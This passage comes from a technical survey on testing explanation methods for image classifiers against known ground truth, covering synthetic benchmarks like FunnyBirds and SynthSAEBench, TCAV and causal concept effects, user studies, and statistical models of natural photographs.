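The species in FunnyBirds have many such spare clues. Each species has 21 possible neighbours that differ from it in a single part. Hesse and colleagues picked only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so the chance that none of those neighbours is in the dataset is about two in three. When none is, any four parts are enough to identify the species. A network that had learned its training labels perfectly would still identify the species with certainty if any one part were missing, so measuring a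 part's importance by how much its removal lowers the network's probability for that species would give all five parts a score of zero.

FunnyBirds measures a part's importance using the raw score that the network computes before converting it to a probability. Removing a part can lower this score even when the remaining parts are enough to identify the class. The measured importances are therefore not all zero, but they show how much each part adds to evidence that may already be sufficient.

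Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing single parts relies on the simplifying assumption that the network processes each part individually. They point out that an attribution map makes the same simplification by giving each feature its own number. The assumption may also explain some of BagNet's lead, because BagNet adds up separate patches and so comes close to satisfying it.

The completeness score is less affected, because some of its checks remove several parts together. Removing both the beak and the wings would show that the first network needs at least one of them. But the deduction for unimportant parts relies on single removals, so a map that correctly highlights both parts would lose points for each. Five parts have only 32 combinations, so it would be easy to render them all and compute exact Shapley values for the network instead.

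### The same birds as silhouettes

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues applied the removal method to black-and-white silhouettes of the birds. Some species look identical without colour, so they dropped three, leaving 47. Their network had an F1 score of 0.89. They compared six explanation methods with the measured importances, giving every pixel of a part the same value.

The similarity score treats the map and the truth as two distributions and adds up the smaller value at each pixel, so a map identical to the truth gets 1. The ranking score is a variant of AUROC, so an uninformative map gets about 0.5.

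| Method | Similarity | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

No method scored above 0.38 on similarity. LIME had the lowest similarity score but the highest ranking score, while the gradient methods were close to chance on ranking. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP based on sampling, begin by dividing the image into patches. The program that makes the patches can easily separate a silhouetted bird from the background. A method can therefore rank most of the bird's pixels above the background without identifying which part of the bird matters, and the low similarity scores suggest that this happened.

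The scores also vary widely around their averages. Integrated Gradients has an average similarity of 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.43, close to the maximum of 0.49 possible for a score between 0 and 1 with this average. Many of its maps must have matched the truth either very well or hardly at all, so few images scored near 0.38.

Removing a part isolates its effect less well in a silhouette than in a rendered scene. Every pixel of the bird is white, so an eye in the middle of the head is invisible. Removing the eye, as the paper defines removal, turns its pixels black and leaves a hole in the head. Any change in the network's score then comes from the hole, because the eye was already invisible.

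In another test, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned each bird's outline into a sequence of distances from its centre. RISE had the highest similarity, at 0.52, but the test did not include the gradient methods.

### A definition of importance that favours the gradient

The third test by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues uses a table with three features, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is 1 if

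$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6$$

A feature's importance here is the change in the network's output when the feature goes down by one step. This definition keeps the input within the range of the training data and requires no baseline. The gradient reached a similarity of 0.98. LORE, which derives rules from cases similar to the one it explains, came second with 0.78, followed by Integrated Gradients with 0.64 and LIME, in last place, with 0.56.

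The gradient's success follows almost entirely from the definition. If $h$ is the step of 0.01 and $e_j$ means "feature $j$ only", then

$$f(x) - f(x - h\,e_j) \approx h\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

The factor $h$ is the same for every feature, so converting the importances to shares of a total cancels it. The gradient would therefore score close to 1 on almost any smooth network, whatever the network had learned.

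A different definition can reverse the order of the methods. In this example, the model is the weighted sum of sines itself, and the point to be explained is (0.9, 0.2, 0.2), where the sum is 0.61. The table gives each feature's share of the total importance.

| Definition or method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: lower the feature by one step | 19% | 54% | 27% |
| Gradient | 18% | 55% | 27% |
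| Truth: set the feature to zero | 81% | 13% | 6% |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline zero | 81% | 13% | 6% |

The sine is almost flat near 0.9, so lowering $x_1$ by one step barely changes the sum, but setting $x_1$ to zero removes most of it. The gradient has a similarity of 0.99 to the one-step truth and 0.37 to the set-to-zero truth, while Integrated Gradients has similarities of 0.38 and 1. Both definitions of truth describe the model correctly, but they answer different questions. The one-step definition shows which small change would affect the output most. Measuring how much each feature's present value contributes to the output requires something like the set-to-zero definition.

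### What people conclude from explanations

Scoring a map doesn't measure whether people learn anything true about the network from looking at it. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) presents a dataset designed to test this. Its images show two kinds of abstract animal, each made of eight blocks. Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and Stretchy has the same pair moved outwards. The experimenter can tie other factors, such as colour or rotation, to the type of animal. In a small study, 30 people looked at images sorted by a network's score. Of the participants, 83% noticed that the network used the position of the limbs, but only 43% found a planted link with colour and 47% found one with rotation.

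Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, then compared this simple display with two kinds of explanation. In their images, the animal's colour gives extra information about its type when the leg position is ambiguous, as it sometimes is. The shape of the blocks, from cubes to spheres, also varies with the legs but adds no information. They changed one factor at a time to find out what the trained network used.

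| Factor | Predictions that changed | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Rotation | 3.5% | 0.001 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the network's score explained by a straight-line relationship with the factor. Block shape barely differs from bending when judged by changed predictions, even though bending has no link to the type of animal. But bending raises or lowers the score at random, while block shape shifts it in a fairly consistent direction. The experimenters therefore had to decide what counts as using a factor, even with full control over the images.

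The main study had 240 participants, each of whom saw one of three displays. The plain display arranged 50 images in columns by the network's score. The counterfactual display showed animals that changed gradually as the score rose or fell. Sixt and colleagues could generate these because their network is invertible, meaning it can turn its internal features back into an image. The concept display highlighted image regions that matched patterns found automatically in the network's internal activity. Participants then judged whether each of five factors was relevant to the network.

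Sixt and colleagues excluded 48 participants for copied answers or serious misunderstandings. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments among the rest.

| Display | All factors | Legs | Colour | Background | Shape | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 90.3 | 71.0 |
| Plain | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 95.8 | 93.0 | 70.4 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

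Overall, the counterfactuals were not significantly better than the plain display. They helped people discover the role of colour but also led more people to think that the background mattered. The background colour shifted slightly in the counterfactual images, by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. Twelve participants noticed the shift and took it as a sign that the network used the background.

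Participants who were shown concept explanations did worse than chance. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, but it wasn't. Highlighting the animal also can't show whether its colour or its shape matters, because both occupy the same pixels. Saliency maps have the same limitation. However, the concepts tested correlated only weakly with the network's score (between 0.21 and 0.34), so the result is stronger evidence against those concepts than against concept explanations in general.

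Researchers can misread explanations too. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen tested such interpretations on networks that play Atari games from screen images. They used versions of the games that let them change one thing in a scene and keep the rest. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. Saliency maps are bright around a tunnel through the wall, which suggests that the network recognises tunnels and aims for them. If so, the bright area should move with the tunnel. But when Atrey and colleagues moved and mirrored the bricks, the pattern did not follow.

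In another game, Amidar, the saliency maps highlighted the score displayed on the screen. When Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in several ways, the network played worse, by an amount that depended on the alteration, but the maps stayed much the same. The researchers recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses about a network and then testing them with interventions.

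## Can explanations other than heat maps be tested this way?

Unlike heat maps, other kinds of explanation can separate an animal's colour from its shape. Some name a concept, some alter the picture until the classifier's output changes, and some describe what the numbers inside a network represent. Each can be checked against a known answer, but that answer has to take the same form as the explanation, so a mask of important pixels isn't enough.

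### Concepts

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measures whether a concept such as "striped" pushes a network towards an answer such as "zebra". The user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and runs both sets through the network. At a chosen layer, the network turns each picture $x$ into a list of numbers, its activations $a(x)$. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations, and the direction $v$ perpendicular to its boundary stands for "striped". For each zebra photograph, the user then computes

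$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$$

where $h$ is the zebra score as a function of the activations. $S(x)$ is positive if a small step in the striped direction raises the score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which this happens. A meaningless concept should score about 0.5, so Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically with 500 different random sets, and discard concepts whose scores don't differ significantly from 0.5.

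To test the method, the researchers wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different noise level $p$, the chance that a random word replaced the correct caption. This fixes the data truth but not the model truth, because at $p = 0$ the caption and the photograph each identify the class, like the two patches that always agree, and a network could use either. So they also tested each network on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network could classify from the photograph alone.

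By this measure, all four networks relied more on the photograph than on the caption for cabs, and TCAV gave the photograph a high score. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the TCAV score for the photograph. The TCAV scores agree well with the measure, but the test covers only four networks, and the ground truth is approximate, as the researchers acknowledge. A network that is accurate without captions may still use a caption when there is one.

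They also showed saliency maps for two of the networks to 50 people and asked how important the photograph and the caption were. People correctly identified the more important one only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

A TCAV score depends only on the sign of $S(x)$, so it doesn't distinguish a strong influence from a weak one. If a network's output is $5u + 0.01v$, small increases in $u$ and $v$ both raise it in every image, and both concepts get the maximum TCAV score of 1. The hard cut-off at zero can also give the score a large variance, according to *α-TCAV* (2026).

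### The effect of changing one concept

With a known generative model, the experimenter can measure the size of the influence directly. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept $C$ on a network's output $f$ as

$$\mathrm{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(C=0)]$$

The symbol $do$ marks an intervention. To intervene, the program draws each test image twice, once with the concept and once without it, and averages the difference in the network's output across images.

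The simplest images contain one bar, which is red or green. The label depends only on whether the bar is horizontal or vertical. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, so the true effect of colour was zero, but TCAV gave it a score of 1.0.

The table gives results for more sets of bars and for photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in. The second column shows how often the concept (red, or the object) appears in each class. "Difference in averages" compares the network's average output on images that contain the concept and images that don't, with no intervention.

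| Images | Concept in each class | True effect | Difference in averages | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The difference in averages for bars comes almost entirely from the data. In the first row, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so a perfect classifier that ignored colour would show a difference of 0.20, close to the reported 0.21.

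TCAV probably fails for a similar reason. If most of the red examples are horizontal, a linear classifier can separate them from the others partly by orientation, so the "red" direction points partly towards "horizontal". But the comparison is a little unfair to TCAV, because its neutral value is 0.5, not 0, and it isn't meant to measure the size of an effect. The clearest evidence against it is the score of 1.0 for a colour the network didn't use.

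The true effect can also miss a concept the network relies on, because it is an average. In the XOR task of XAI-TRIS, changing the T from bright to dark reverses the correct answer in every image, from class 0 to class 1 in half of them and from class 1 to class 0 in the other half. These effects cancel, so a perfect network would have a causal concept effect of zero for a shape it needs. Averaging the size of each change instead of the signed change would avoid this.

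Goyal and colleagues also tried to estimate the effect with a learned image generator instead of the drawing program. When the generator produced both images of each pair, the estimate for the most biased bars was 0.59, close to the true value of 0.58. When it started from an existing image and produced only the altered version, the estimate was 0.30. They could tell which estimate was more accurate only because they knew the true value.

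Some methods find concepts automatically instead of requiring examples from the user. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (2023) tests such methods on toy images, each with up to 15 shapes scattered on a canvas. Fixed rules determine 15 labels from the first five shapes alone, so a correct method should find those five. The experimenters also made the other ten shapes tend to appear with those five, which can mislead a method that relies on correlation.

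### Counterfactual images

For a counterfactual image, the known answer is the factor that must change for the network to change its decision. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) tested four methods on a drawn dataset called Square. Its images vary in four factors: the square's brightness, the background's brightness, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. The square's brightness sets the label, but the background's brightness was correlated with it in training. The background covers more pixels, and the network learned to use the background's brightness.

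Suppose both brightnesses range from 0 to 1 and the network computes $0.8B + 0.2F - 0.5$, where $B$ is the brightness of the background and $F$ that of the square. When both are 0.2, the output is −0.3. Raising the background alone to just over 0.575 makes the output positive, but raising the square alone, even to 1, leaves it at −0.14. A faithful counterfactual therefore has to change the background, even though the label depends on the square.

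Bender and colleagues' main scores for Square are below, in per cent. "Flipped" is how often the method changed the network's answer. "Confirmed" is the share of those images that also changed the answer of a second network, trained to imitate the first. This check screens out tiny, meaningless changes that work only because of quirks in one network's weights. "Dominant" is how often the image changed in the dominant feature, divided by how often that feature really dominates, so it can exceed 100. "Gain" is the share of the network's errors that disappear after retraining on corrected data, measured on images without the misleading correlation. A simulated user who knows the true factors proposes the corrected data after looking at the counterfactuals.

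| Method | Flipped | Confirmed | Dominant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4 | 100.0 | 36.7 | 0.0 |
| DiME | 31.9 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| FastDiME | 24.0 | 36.7 | 7.4 | −3.3 |
| SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 93.4 |

ACE's perfect score for confirmed changes is based on only the 3.4% of images that it flipped. SCE looks far better than the rest, but it is Bender and colleagues' own method, and several of the scores favor features they built into it. For instance, SCE searches for changes using an imitation of the original network, and the "confirmed" score checks the result on another imitation. The gain is harder to dismiss, because it depends on whether the retrained network makes fewer errors.

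They also planted a copyright tag that correlated with smiling on photographs of faces. FastDiME had the highest dominant rate on these photographs, 86.6 against 81.7 for SCE, but its gain was only 8, against 70 for SCE. A method can change the right feature and still produce pictures of little use for repairing the network.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways of removing such shortcuts and found that retraining with counterfactuals was the most consistently effective. This supports the usefulness of these images, but Bender also helped develop that method, so an independent test is still missing.

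Medical researchers have planted causes too. In *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023), 90% of the chest X-rays of sick patients have a black dot with a 9-pixel radius in the centre. If a classifier uses the dot, a counterfactual that removes the dot and leaves the lungs alone correctly explains that classifier, even though it doesn't show what healthy lungs look like and would score badly for medical realism. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) likewise evaluates how well generators edit images, not how well the edits explain a classifier.

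### Factors in learned representations

Some networks learn to compress an image into a short list of numbers from which they can redraw it. Researchers hope each number will correspond to one factor, such as size or position, so that a person can interpret the list. They call a representation with this property disentangled.

The usual test set is dSprites, a collection of 64×64 black-and-white images. Five factors determine each image: shape, rotation, size, horizontal position and vertical position. The experimenter trains a network on the images alone, then compares the numbers it produces for each image with the five factors.

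One common score is the mutual information gap. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor $v_k$, find the number $z_j$ in the representation that reveals most about it, subtract what the second-best number reveals, and divide by the factor's total uncertainty $H(v_k)$:

$$\mathrm{gap}_k = \frac{I(z_{\text{best}}; v_k) - I(z_{\text{second}}; v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

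The score is the average over the factors. For example, two independent factors, $v_1$ and $v_2$, might each be 0 or 1 with equal chance. The representation $(v_1, v_2)$ scores 1, because for each factor, one number contains the full bit of information and the other contains none. The representation $(v_1 + v_2,\ v_1 - v_2)$ contains the same information but scores 0, because each of its numbers contains half a bit about each factor.

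This score's formula includes the factors, so nobody can compute it for photographs whose factors are unknown. Other properties of the network can't replace it. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) describes training more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and finding no apparent way to pick out the well-disentangled ones without information about the factors. The paper also proves that images alone can't determine the factors without further assumptions.

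Even with known factors, the scores don't always measure the same notion of disentanglement, according to *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of that study. The review *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) reports that five of six scores in a large comparison were correlated on dSprites, which has the simplest images, but only mildly correlated on more realistic datasets.

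Some researchers have tried to do without the factors. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) proposes such a score, but supports it by showing that it ranks models on dSprites much as the factor-based scores do. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) instead asked people to adjust the numbers in a representation until the redrawn image matched a target. Success on this task separated entangled from disentangled models on synthetic data more reliably than success on simpler tasks did. The task also works on real images such as handwritten digits. It measures whether people can understand and control the numbers, which isn't quite the same as whether the numbers match the causes of the image.

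### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder splits a network's internal activity into candidate features. It rewrites the activations at one layer as a weighted sum of learned directions, with most weights at zero for any given input. Each weight is called a latent. Ideally, one latent would be active for dogs' ears and another for grass. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so researchers test the method on artificial activations.

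*Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses a simple recipe: pick a group of features, activate a few of them, and add up their directions with random weights. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, offer a much larger standard version. It has 16,384 features, each with a direction $d_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions. The activity for one sample is

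$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

where $b$ is a constant and $c_i$ is zero unless feature $i$ is active. On average only 34 features are active at once, with typical strengths between 4 and 5. Some features are common and others rare. Most belong to a hierarchy, in which "golden retriever" could be active only if "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" never are together.

More than 16,000 directions can't all be at right angles in 768 dimensions, so they interfere. Two random directions have a typical overlap of about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. When 34 other features are active, a measurement along one feature's direction picks up noise of roughly $4.5 \times 0.036 \times \sqrt{34} \approx 0.9$, which is clearly smaller than a real signal of 4 or 5.

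Two main scores measure recovery. The first is the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions, with each learned direction paired with a different true one to make the overall match as close as possible. A perfect match scores 1, while random directions would score about 0.15 at most. The second is the F1 score of each latent as a detector for its closest true feature.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of sparse autoencoder, the best of which reached an F1 score of about 0.88. Linear detectors trained with the true answers averaged 0.974, so the autoencoders failed to extract some of the available information. Part of the shortfall comes from a deliberate choice to give the autoencoders only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, which imitates the situation in large language models.

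Matching Pursuit, a type that selects its latents one after another, reproduced the activity best but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers packed the directions into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) found an even wider gap on their own synthetic data, where three of four leading types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Good reconstruction therefore appears to be weak evidence that the features are right.

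Researchers can also use known features to test the scores they apply to real networks. Chanin (2026) examined six of these scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* One, Spurious Correlation Removal, trains a detector on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are male, then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. On synthetic activity, better autoencoders tended to score worse when the test switched off many latents. On a real language model, when the test switched off 500 latents, this score and a related one, Targeted Probe Perturbation, fell as training went on. A variant of probing, which checks how well a few latents can identify a concept, was the most reliable.

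Two of the six scores couldn't be tested on synthetic activity at all. One of them asks a language model to describe a latent in words, and an arbitrary direction has no meaning to describe. (Researchers have tested text descriptions of single neurons in image networks with generated pictures instead.)

### What the artificial activity takes for granted

The synthetic activity follows the linear representation hypothesis, under which a network represents each concept as a fixed direction and adds together the directions of the active concepts. Sparse autoencoders depend on the same hypothesis. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, because a method that fails even when this hypothesis holds is unlikely to work on a real network.

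Success doesn't work the same way, because a sparse autoencoder can produce a neat list of features even when the network's activity contains none of the kind it assumes. Suppose a network represents the direction a dog is facing as a point on a circle, so that the only factor is the angle and there are no separate features. An autoencoder with 12 latents, one active at a time, could space its directions 30 degrees apart and explain 97.7% of the variance. A researcher who saw that each latent was active for a narrow range of poses might conclude that the network has 12 pose detectors.

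Tests on real activity do little to rule this out. When Korznikov and colleagues restricted parts of their autoencoders to random values, the restricted versions did about as well on real activity as fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the network's behaviour.

SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns seen in language models, including which types of autoencoder do well. This is the best argument for its realism, but it is only some evidence, because activity with a different structure might produce the same ranking. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real network has or how strongly they are correlated, and that the benchmark may omit phenomena nobody has thought of. However, they go too far in concluding that the bottleneck is the autoencoders and not the hypothesis. Their results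 show that autoencoders fall short even when the hypothesis holds, but the hypothesis may also fail in real networks.

The activity also comes from a formula, without an input image or a classification decision. An autoencoder that recovered every direction would have found what the activity contains, but the test couldn't show which features a classifier uses for its answer. Transformers with a preset mechanism, such as those from Tracr and InterpBench, have a known path from input to output, but most of them process strings of symbols rather than images.

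## Why is it so hard to write a generative model of real photographs?

Researchers who want a known answer have mostly drawn or rendered their own pictures. To run the same test on photographs of dogs, someone would need a program that meets four requirements at once:

- It has named factors, such as ear shape, coat colour and light, that the experimenter can set separately.
- A written rule turns the factors into the label.
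- The program records which pixels each factor affects.
- Its images have the same distribution as photographs, so that every kind of picture turns up as often as it does among real ones.

In the notation $x = g(z, \varepsilon)$ and $y = h(z)$, the first three require someone to know $z$, $h$ and $g$, and the last requires $x$ to look like a real photograph. Existing image sets meet some of these requirements, but none meets all of them.

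| Images | Separate factors | Written rule | Known place | Like photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI-TRIS on white noise | yes | yes | yes | no |
| FunnyBirds | yes | yes | yes | no |
| XAI-TRIS on ImageNet crops | for the planted shape | yes | for the planted shape | background only |
| Photographs of dogs | no | no | no | yes |

The last column matters because a network learns whatever cues its training images contain, and an explanation method can work well on one kind of image and badly on another, as the stadium backgrounds in SMERF showed.

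### The space of possible images

Image classifiers commonly take inputs of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Each number can take 256 values, so there are $256^{150{,}528}$, or about $10^{362{,}507}$, possible images. Nearly all of them look like static. Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, points out that an image filled in at random practically never contains a tree. He suggests that the set of natural images may be something like beer foam, a thin mesh of liquid that runs throughout a space but fills almost none of it.

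File compression gives a rough idea of how thin the mesh is. According to Ruderman, the compression programs of his time made image files about ten times smaller. An uncompressed image of this size takes up 1,204,224 bits, a tenth of that is 120,422 bits, and only about $10^{36{,}251}$ different files of that length exist. If every photograph fits into such a file, photographs make up at most about one in $10^{326{,}000}$ of the possible images. (These programs throw away fine detail, so one file really represents many nearly identical pictures.)

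Real photographs are hard to model because nobody has a formula for generating them, and counting the patterns in existing photographs can't replace one. Image size alone isn't the obstacle, since a line of algebra describes how to make an XAI-TRIS image, which has 4,096 pixels. *Stochastic Models for Generic Images* (Mumford and Gidas, 2001) explains why counting fails by comparing images with text. Claude Shannon counted how often letters, groups of letters and pairs of words occur in English, and random text generated from these counts came closer and closer to real English. The same exercise for greyscale images might start with blocks of 3 by 3 pixels, but these already have $256^9$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, possible contents. ImageNet has about 1.4 million photographs. At 224 by 224 pixels, each one contains 49,284 overlapping blocks, which gives one observed block for every 70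 billion possible ones. Even a complete table of counts would only describe patches far too small to show an ear.

### Clouds

The alternative to counting is to find a few regularities that all photographs share and generate images that have them. The best-known regularity is the power spectrum. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark at different frequencies, and the spectrum lists the power of each wave. In photographs, doubling the frequency cuts the power to roughly a quarter, whatever the starting frequency. Ruderman relates this to the way objects can appear at any size, because they can be at any distance from the camera.

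Noise with this spectrum is easy to generate by giving each wave the right average strength and a random position. The result is a Gaussian model, fully specified by the average brightness and the covariance of each pair of pixels. Mumford and Gidas write that such a model can at best produce something that looks like clouds. An edge appears where many waves of different lengths rise at the same place. The spectrum contains the strengths of the waves but not their alignment, so an image made this way has no outlines.

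Photographs also differ from Gaussian noise in the differences between horizontally neighbouring pixels. In a photograph, most of these differences are close to zero because both pixels lie on the same surface, but a few are very large because an edge runs between them. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, roughly describes this pattern. Under that distribution, a difference of more than five standard deviations occurs about 42 times in a 224 by 224 image, compared with about once in 35 such images of Gaussian noise.

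### Dead leaves

One can produce edges by covering the picture with opaque shapes. The dead leaves model, first developed to study porous materials, drops shapes at random so that they hide one another, like leaves on the ground. In *Occlusion Models for Natural Images*, Lee, Mumford and Huang (2001) used discs of uniform grey and made the frequency of a radius $r$ proportional to $1/r^3$, which keeps the statistics nearly the same when one zooms in or out. They had to set a minimum radius to stop microscopic discs from covering everything, and a maximum to stop a single disc from filling the image.

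The model is simple enough to solve for two pixels. Find the front-most disc that covers at least one of them. If it covers both, they have the same grey, and otherwise their greys are independent. With $P$ for the probability that both lie on the same disc and $f$ for the distribution of greys, the joint distribution of the two values $a$ and $b$ is

$$K(a, b) = (1 - P)\,f(a)\,f(b) + P\,f(a)\,\delta(a - b)$$

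where $\delta$ is zero unless $a = b$. For radii between an eighth of a pixel and 2,048 pixels, the formula that Lee and colleagues give for $P$ works out at about 58% for neighbouring pixels and 23% for pixels 32 apart.

They compared these images with two large databases of photographs and found good agreement on several statistics, including the distribution of differences between neighbours and the joint behaviour of simple edge filters. *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion* (2010) derives the probability of any image feature in the model and how that feature relates to the hidden objects that caused it. The dead leaves model is therefore a fully known generative model. An experimenter could label each image by whether its largest visible disc is bright or dark, train a network and know the data truth for every pixel, but the images would contain only discs, not the objects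 found in real photographs.

The simulated images also differ from photographs in their pixel statistics. Lee and colleagues fitted their two-pixel formula to real photographs, with some allowance for variation within an object. In the photographs, but not in the simulated images, two pixels on the same "object" differed more the further apart they were. They attribute this to real objects having parts that have parts of their own, as a forest has trees and the trees have leaves. They also found more horizontal and vertical structure in photographs, which contain horizons, tree trunks and buildings. They suggest adding texture and parts to the model, and placing objects in groups instead of independently.

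*VibrantLeaves* (Achddou, Gousseau and colleagues, 2025) added some of this. Its shapes have corners, holes and curved edges. Distorted sine waves produce repeating textures like brick walls or zebra fur, and fine noise imitates grass and sand. The program blurs objects according to depth and tilts some surfaces. A network trained on these images to remove noise from photographs came within 0.72 decibels, on average, of one trained on real photographs, which means its squared error was about 18% higher. This is impressive for a program that contains no dogs, faces or houses. It does take its colours from randomly chosen photographs, because colours picked uniformly look unnatural.

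However, removing noise depends mostly on small neighbourhoods of pixels, and Achddou and colleagues say that realism and meaningful content matter more for classification. In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021), Baradad, Wulff and colleagues measured something closer to what classification requires. They trained a network without labels on about 1.3 million images of one kind, so that it learned to match different crops of the same image. They then kept the network fixed and trained a linear classifier on top of it, using labelled ImageNet photographs.

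| Images the network learned from | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 4.4% |
| Dead leaves with several shapes | 20.0% |
| Fractals | 23.9% |
| Noise with photograph-like spectrum, colours and edge statistics | 35.3% |
| Output of an untrained image-generating network | 38.1% |
| Mixture of four synthetic sets | 40.1% |
| Photographs of places | 55.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 67.5% |

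Dead leaves images match many statistics of photographs, yet they were worse training material than textured noise with no separate objects. The table doesn't directly measure how similar two distributions are. Baradad and colleagues find that variety matters as well as naturalness, and that a varied but unnatural set can do better than a more natural one. Even the best mixture is 27 points behind ImageNet, however, and they concede that their statistical models don't capture the full richness of natural images.

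### How things go together in a scene

A generative model could describe the scene itself, with a dog, a lawn, a fence and the sun, instead of relying on simple statistics. A rendering engine can draw such a scene, but the model also needs the probability of each combination, and nobody knows how often each one occurs in real photographs.

Thirty yes-or-no factors (is there grass, is the dog on a lead, is it raining) have over a billion combinations, each with its own probability. A designer of synthetic data can avoid specifying each probability by making the factors independent, but the factors in real photographs are correlated. For example, huskies appear in snow more often than chihuahuas do, and people photograph small dogs indoors.

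These frequencies affect the correct explanation. Suppose two breeds are equally common, and the visible ear shape matches the breed in 90% of pictures. The background, lawn or sofa, matches the breed in a fraction $q$ of pictures. Given the breed, the ears and background are independent. The Bayes-optimal classifier adds the evidence from each in log-odds. The ears contribute $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ and the background contributes $\ln(q/(1-q))$, each in one direction or the other.

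| $q$ | Evidence from ears | Evidence from background |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 2.20 | 2.94 |

When $q$ is 0.5, a correct map should leave the lawn blank, but when $q$ is 0.95, the lawn outweighs the ears whenever the two disagree. A designer who guesses $q$ wrongly may therefore produce lifelike pictures and still test explanations of a different kind of classifier.

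The generative model also has to include things with no link to the label. Haufe and colleagues name lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the dog as possible suppressor variables in image classification. A network's gain from correcting for the light depends on how the light varies across the photographs and which surfaces share it.

Even the noise is hard to model. Mumford had been modeling an image as a clean drawing plus random static, but he found that most of the irregularity in actual pixel values came from small or distant objects that the camera couldn't resolve. He called this clutter. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, $\varepsilon$ consists of thousands of blades of grass, each with its own shape and shadow, and a network may pick up cues from them.

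The requirement that each factor have a known place is also harder to meet in real photographs. In XAI-TRIS, the T affects only the pixels it covers. A real dog casts a shadow on the lawn, the grass reflects green light onto the dog's belly, and the direction of the sun affects every outdoor pixel. A program could record these effects, but someone would still have to decide whether the shadow counts as part of the dog.

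### Labels without a written rule

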